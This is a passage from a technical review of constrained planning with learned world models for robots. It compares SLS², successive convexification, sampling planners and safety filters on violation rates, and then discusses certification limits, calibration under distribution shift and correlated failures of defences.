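| SLS² | 100% | 100% | 94% | 94% | 100% | 89% |
| No tubes | 100% | 97% | 31% | 28% | 69% | 61% |
| No tubes, no ellipsoid | 100% | 97% | 25% | 22% | 78% | 69% |
| Latent safety filter | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 37% | 37% |
| Penalty for leaving safe data | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 57% | 57% |
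| No constraint | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 54% | 54% |

The tubes made the planner much safer on the cube and the rope. Without them, it could choose a plan that only just met the constraint, so a small prediction error was enough to cause a violation. Removing the ellipsoid of familiar states had no clear effect, making the planner slightly less safe on the cube and slightly safer on the rope.

The safety filter did no better than the unconstrained planner on the cube and worse on the rope. Nath and colleagues attribute the rope result to the filter's safety value function, which couldn't distinguish safe rope states from unsafe ones. The result is therefore stronger evidence about the value function they trained than about filters in general, and the same filter was perfect on Reacher.

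On the rope, SLS² failed to reach the goal in 11% of runs, while the unconstrained planner always reached it. The tubes added little computing time, but planning took 0.36 seconds per step on the cube and 0.65 on the rope, though the tasks run at 20 steps a second. To save time, the solver improves each plan only once per step instead of repeating until it converges. It also starts from a plan that MPPI finds with 512 or 2,048 samples a round, so SLS² still depends on sampling.

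Observing no violations in 35 trials is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 8%. Push-T, in which a T-shaped block must be pushed into place, was tested only without constraints. The gradient planner succeeded in 52% of those runs, compared with less than 3% for three other world models that planned with CEM. The test on real robot arms also used neither tubes nor safety constraints.

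### Successive convexification

Younger keeps the plan inside a learned constraint without adding a tube for model error. The planner searches for actions that

> maximise the predicted reward over H steps plus the task value of s(H), minus a small penalty on large actions
>
> subject to s(k+1) = f(s(k), a(k)) and h(s(k+1)) ≥ 0.95 h(s(k)) for k = 0, …, H−1.

Here h is a network's estimate of the distance to the nearest hazard, minus a margin ε. This is the control barrier condition with η = 0.05, so a ten-step plan can use at most 40% of the remaining distance. Like the version Zeng and colleagues tested, this condition ignores speed, so it doesn't guarantee recursive feasibility.

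Neural networks make this problem nonconvex. *Successive convexification* replaces it with a series of easier problems:

1. Start from a plan and run it through the model.
2. Approximate the dynamics, reward, task value and barrier condition by linear functions around that plan.
3. Solve the resulting convex problem, with a penalty for moving far from the current plan. The solution may break the barrier condition, but at a high cost.
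4. Run the new plan through the full model. Keep it if the improvement is at least a quarter of what the approximation predicted. Otherwise, increase the penalty and try again.
5. Repeat until the plan hardly changes, or stop after 40 rounds.

The braking car shows how this works. Starting from the plan to coast twice at (4, 3), the linear approximation of the terminal constraint is

> 16 + 4.5a(0) + 3.5a(1) ≤ 10.

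The plan that takes the car as far as possible under this constraint is a(0) = −0.56 and a(1) = −1 (ignoring the penalty for large changes). By the exact formula, the car would then stop at 11.2, which is still too far. A new approximation around this plan gives a(0) = −0.97 and a stopping point of 10.08. The next approximation gives full braking in both steps, which is the only permitted plan.

The approximations are reliable only if the networks don't curve too sharply. Younger therefore limits each network's *Lipschitz constant*, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs, by scaling down its weights after every training update. The networks also use activation functions without sudden changes of slope. Together, these measures guarantee that the linear approximation's error is at most βd²/2 after a change of size d. For typical settings β is at most 104,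 so the error is at most 0.52 for a change of 0.1 and 0.0052 for a change of 0.01.

The method improves a plan locally, so its result depends on the starting plan. Younger first runs a small MPPI search with 512 sequences per round, then starts from either the plan found by that search or the rest of the previous plan, whichever scores better. The final plan can therefore never score worse in the model than the plan from the MPPI search.

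### Comparison with sampling at equal computing time

Younger tested the planner, with models trained only on recorded data, on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks in which a simulated robot drives to goals among hazards. Each run ended at the first violation. MPPI and CEM used the same models and barrier condition. They drew 128 times as many sequences as the small MPPI search so that all three planners took about the same time.

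In the main comparison, successive convexification violated a constraint in 21% of runs and each sampler did so in 25%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across all six models with a ten-step horizon, the violation rates were nearly equal. Without the sampled start, successive convexification failed in 58% of runs in the main comparison.

The next table shows how its results differed from those of the samplers on the easier task, with 30 runs for each horizon.

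| Horizon | Violations vs MPPI | Violations vs CEM | Reward vs MPPI | Reward vs CEM | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | −17 points | −10 points | −0.10 | +0.21 | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| 20 steps | −3 points | −3 points | +0.65 | +0.93 | 2.2 |
| 30 steps | +3 points | +3 points | +1.13 | +0.98 | 3.6 |

Successive convexification earned clearly more reward at the longer horizons. But at 20 steps, the samplers earned about as much with only 512 sequences a round and were far faster. Drawing more sequences didn't make the samplers safer. On the easier task with a ten-step horizon, CEM's violation rate was 18% with 512 sequences a round and 26% with 65,536. This suggests that errors in the learned model caused more of the violations than poor search did.

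On the easier task, increasing the margin ε from zero to half a metre reduced violations from 57% to 7%. On the task with more hazards, violations fell from 37% to 13% and then rose to 43% at the largest margin, because the planner often found no plan that kept the robot that far from every hazard.

### What an optimality report certifies

For each plan, successive convexification reports one of three outcomes:

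- *Certified*: the plan satisfies the barrier condition in the model, and no small change would improve it to first order.
- *No permitted plan nearby*: the search has settled, but the plan still breaks the barrier condition.
- *Not converged*: the search reached its limit of 40 rounds.

With a ten-step horizon and a Lipschitz limit of 1.5, the planner certified 58% to 97% of its plans, depending on the task and margin. The search converged less often with longer horizons, for 53% of plans at 20 steps and 32% at 30, and those figures include any plans that still violated the barrier condition. In 18 of 20 comparisons, the search reached its 40-round limit less often on models with a Lipschitz limit than on models without one.

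These reports cover only plans near the starting plan. If a robot's starting plan passes an obstacle on the left, the search may report that no permitted plan is nearby even though there is room on the right. A certified plan may also be much worse than a route that was not searched.

More importantly, the reports describe only the learned model. If the barrier network overlooks a hazard, the planner can certify a plan that drives into it. In the experiments, the barrier condition was still a useful warning. With a margin of at least 0.1 metres, 0.04% of plans that met the condition were followed by a violation within the planning horizon, compared with 3% of those that didn't. MPPI and CEM showed the same pattern, so the warning comes from the learned barrier rather than the optimality report.

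For each planner, 93% to 98% of violations followed such a warning. The robot had no backup policy, so it carried out the flagged plans anyway. Younger suggests triggering a backup policy when the planner reports that no permitted plan is nearby.

### When conditions change after calibration

Worn brakes, which slow the car by 0.9 per step instead of the 1 in the planner's model, affect both methods. Successive convexification would still certify full braking at (4, 3), because it checks the plan only against the model. At (7, 2.1) it would correctly report that no permitted plan exists, but by then the crash would be unavoidable.

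Conformal prediction would detect the 0.1 error if the calibration data came from a car with worn brakes, and the wider tube would make the planner brake earlier. If the data came from a car with new brakes, the tube would be too narrow and the stated probability would no longer apply. The ellipsoid of familiar states wouldn't reveal the problem, because the car's positions and speeds would all look normal.

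Srinivasan and colleagues calculate how much probability such a change can cost. They give calibration point i a weight wᵢ that is larger if the point is close to the planned state and action. A bound designed to fail with probability α then holds with probability at least

> 1 − α − (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ).

Here dᵢ measures, from 0 to 1, how much the distribution of the scores changes when point i and the new transition are swapped. For a whole tube, the subtracted sum doubles, and there is a further loss that depends on the tube's size. If α is 1% per step and the weighted sum is 0.02, the chance of failure is up to 5% per step even without that further loss. Over ten steps, this lowers the guaranteed probability from 90% to 50%. The robot can't calculate dᵢ during operation because it doesn't know how the new errors are distributed.

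The planner itself can cause such a change. The calibration data for SLS² came from the same expert runs as its training data, but in operation the planner chooses the actions and may visit different states. Adjusting the margins changes the planner's behaviour again. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that updated margins can invalidate a conformal guarantee for this reason, and accounts for the resulting shift in the errors. *When Environments Shift* (2026) presents prediction regions designed to remain valid in a changed environment, but its guarantee for a whole run assumes that the planner finds a permitted plan at every step.

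### Defences that fail together

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey 163 works in *Towards Safe World Models* and group defences by where they act, from checks on training data and uncertainty estimates to constrained planners, safety filters, and monitoring and rollback after updates. They warn that a filter can fail together with the planner if both rely on the same faulty camera or latent state. SLS² has this weakness because its error bounds, safety classifier and ellipsoid all use one encoder, so all three would miss a hazard that the encoder discards. Updating the encoder can also invalidate the calibration, so a designer would have to repeat it each time.

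The survey also identifies gaps in how researchers test these systems. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting how often a planner finds no permitted plan and how often its candidates include a known safe alternative, since even a perfect ranking can't help if every candidate is unsafe. They suggest separating results for normal operation, natural changes in conditions, rare hazards and deliberate attacks. They point out that a 5% risk limit is meaningful only if violations occur at that rate where the robot operates. The safety results for SLS² and successive convexification come from the same simulated tasks as their training data, so neither method has yet been tested this way.
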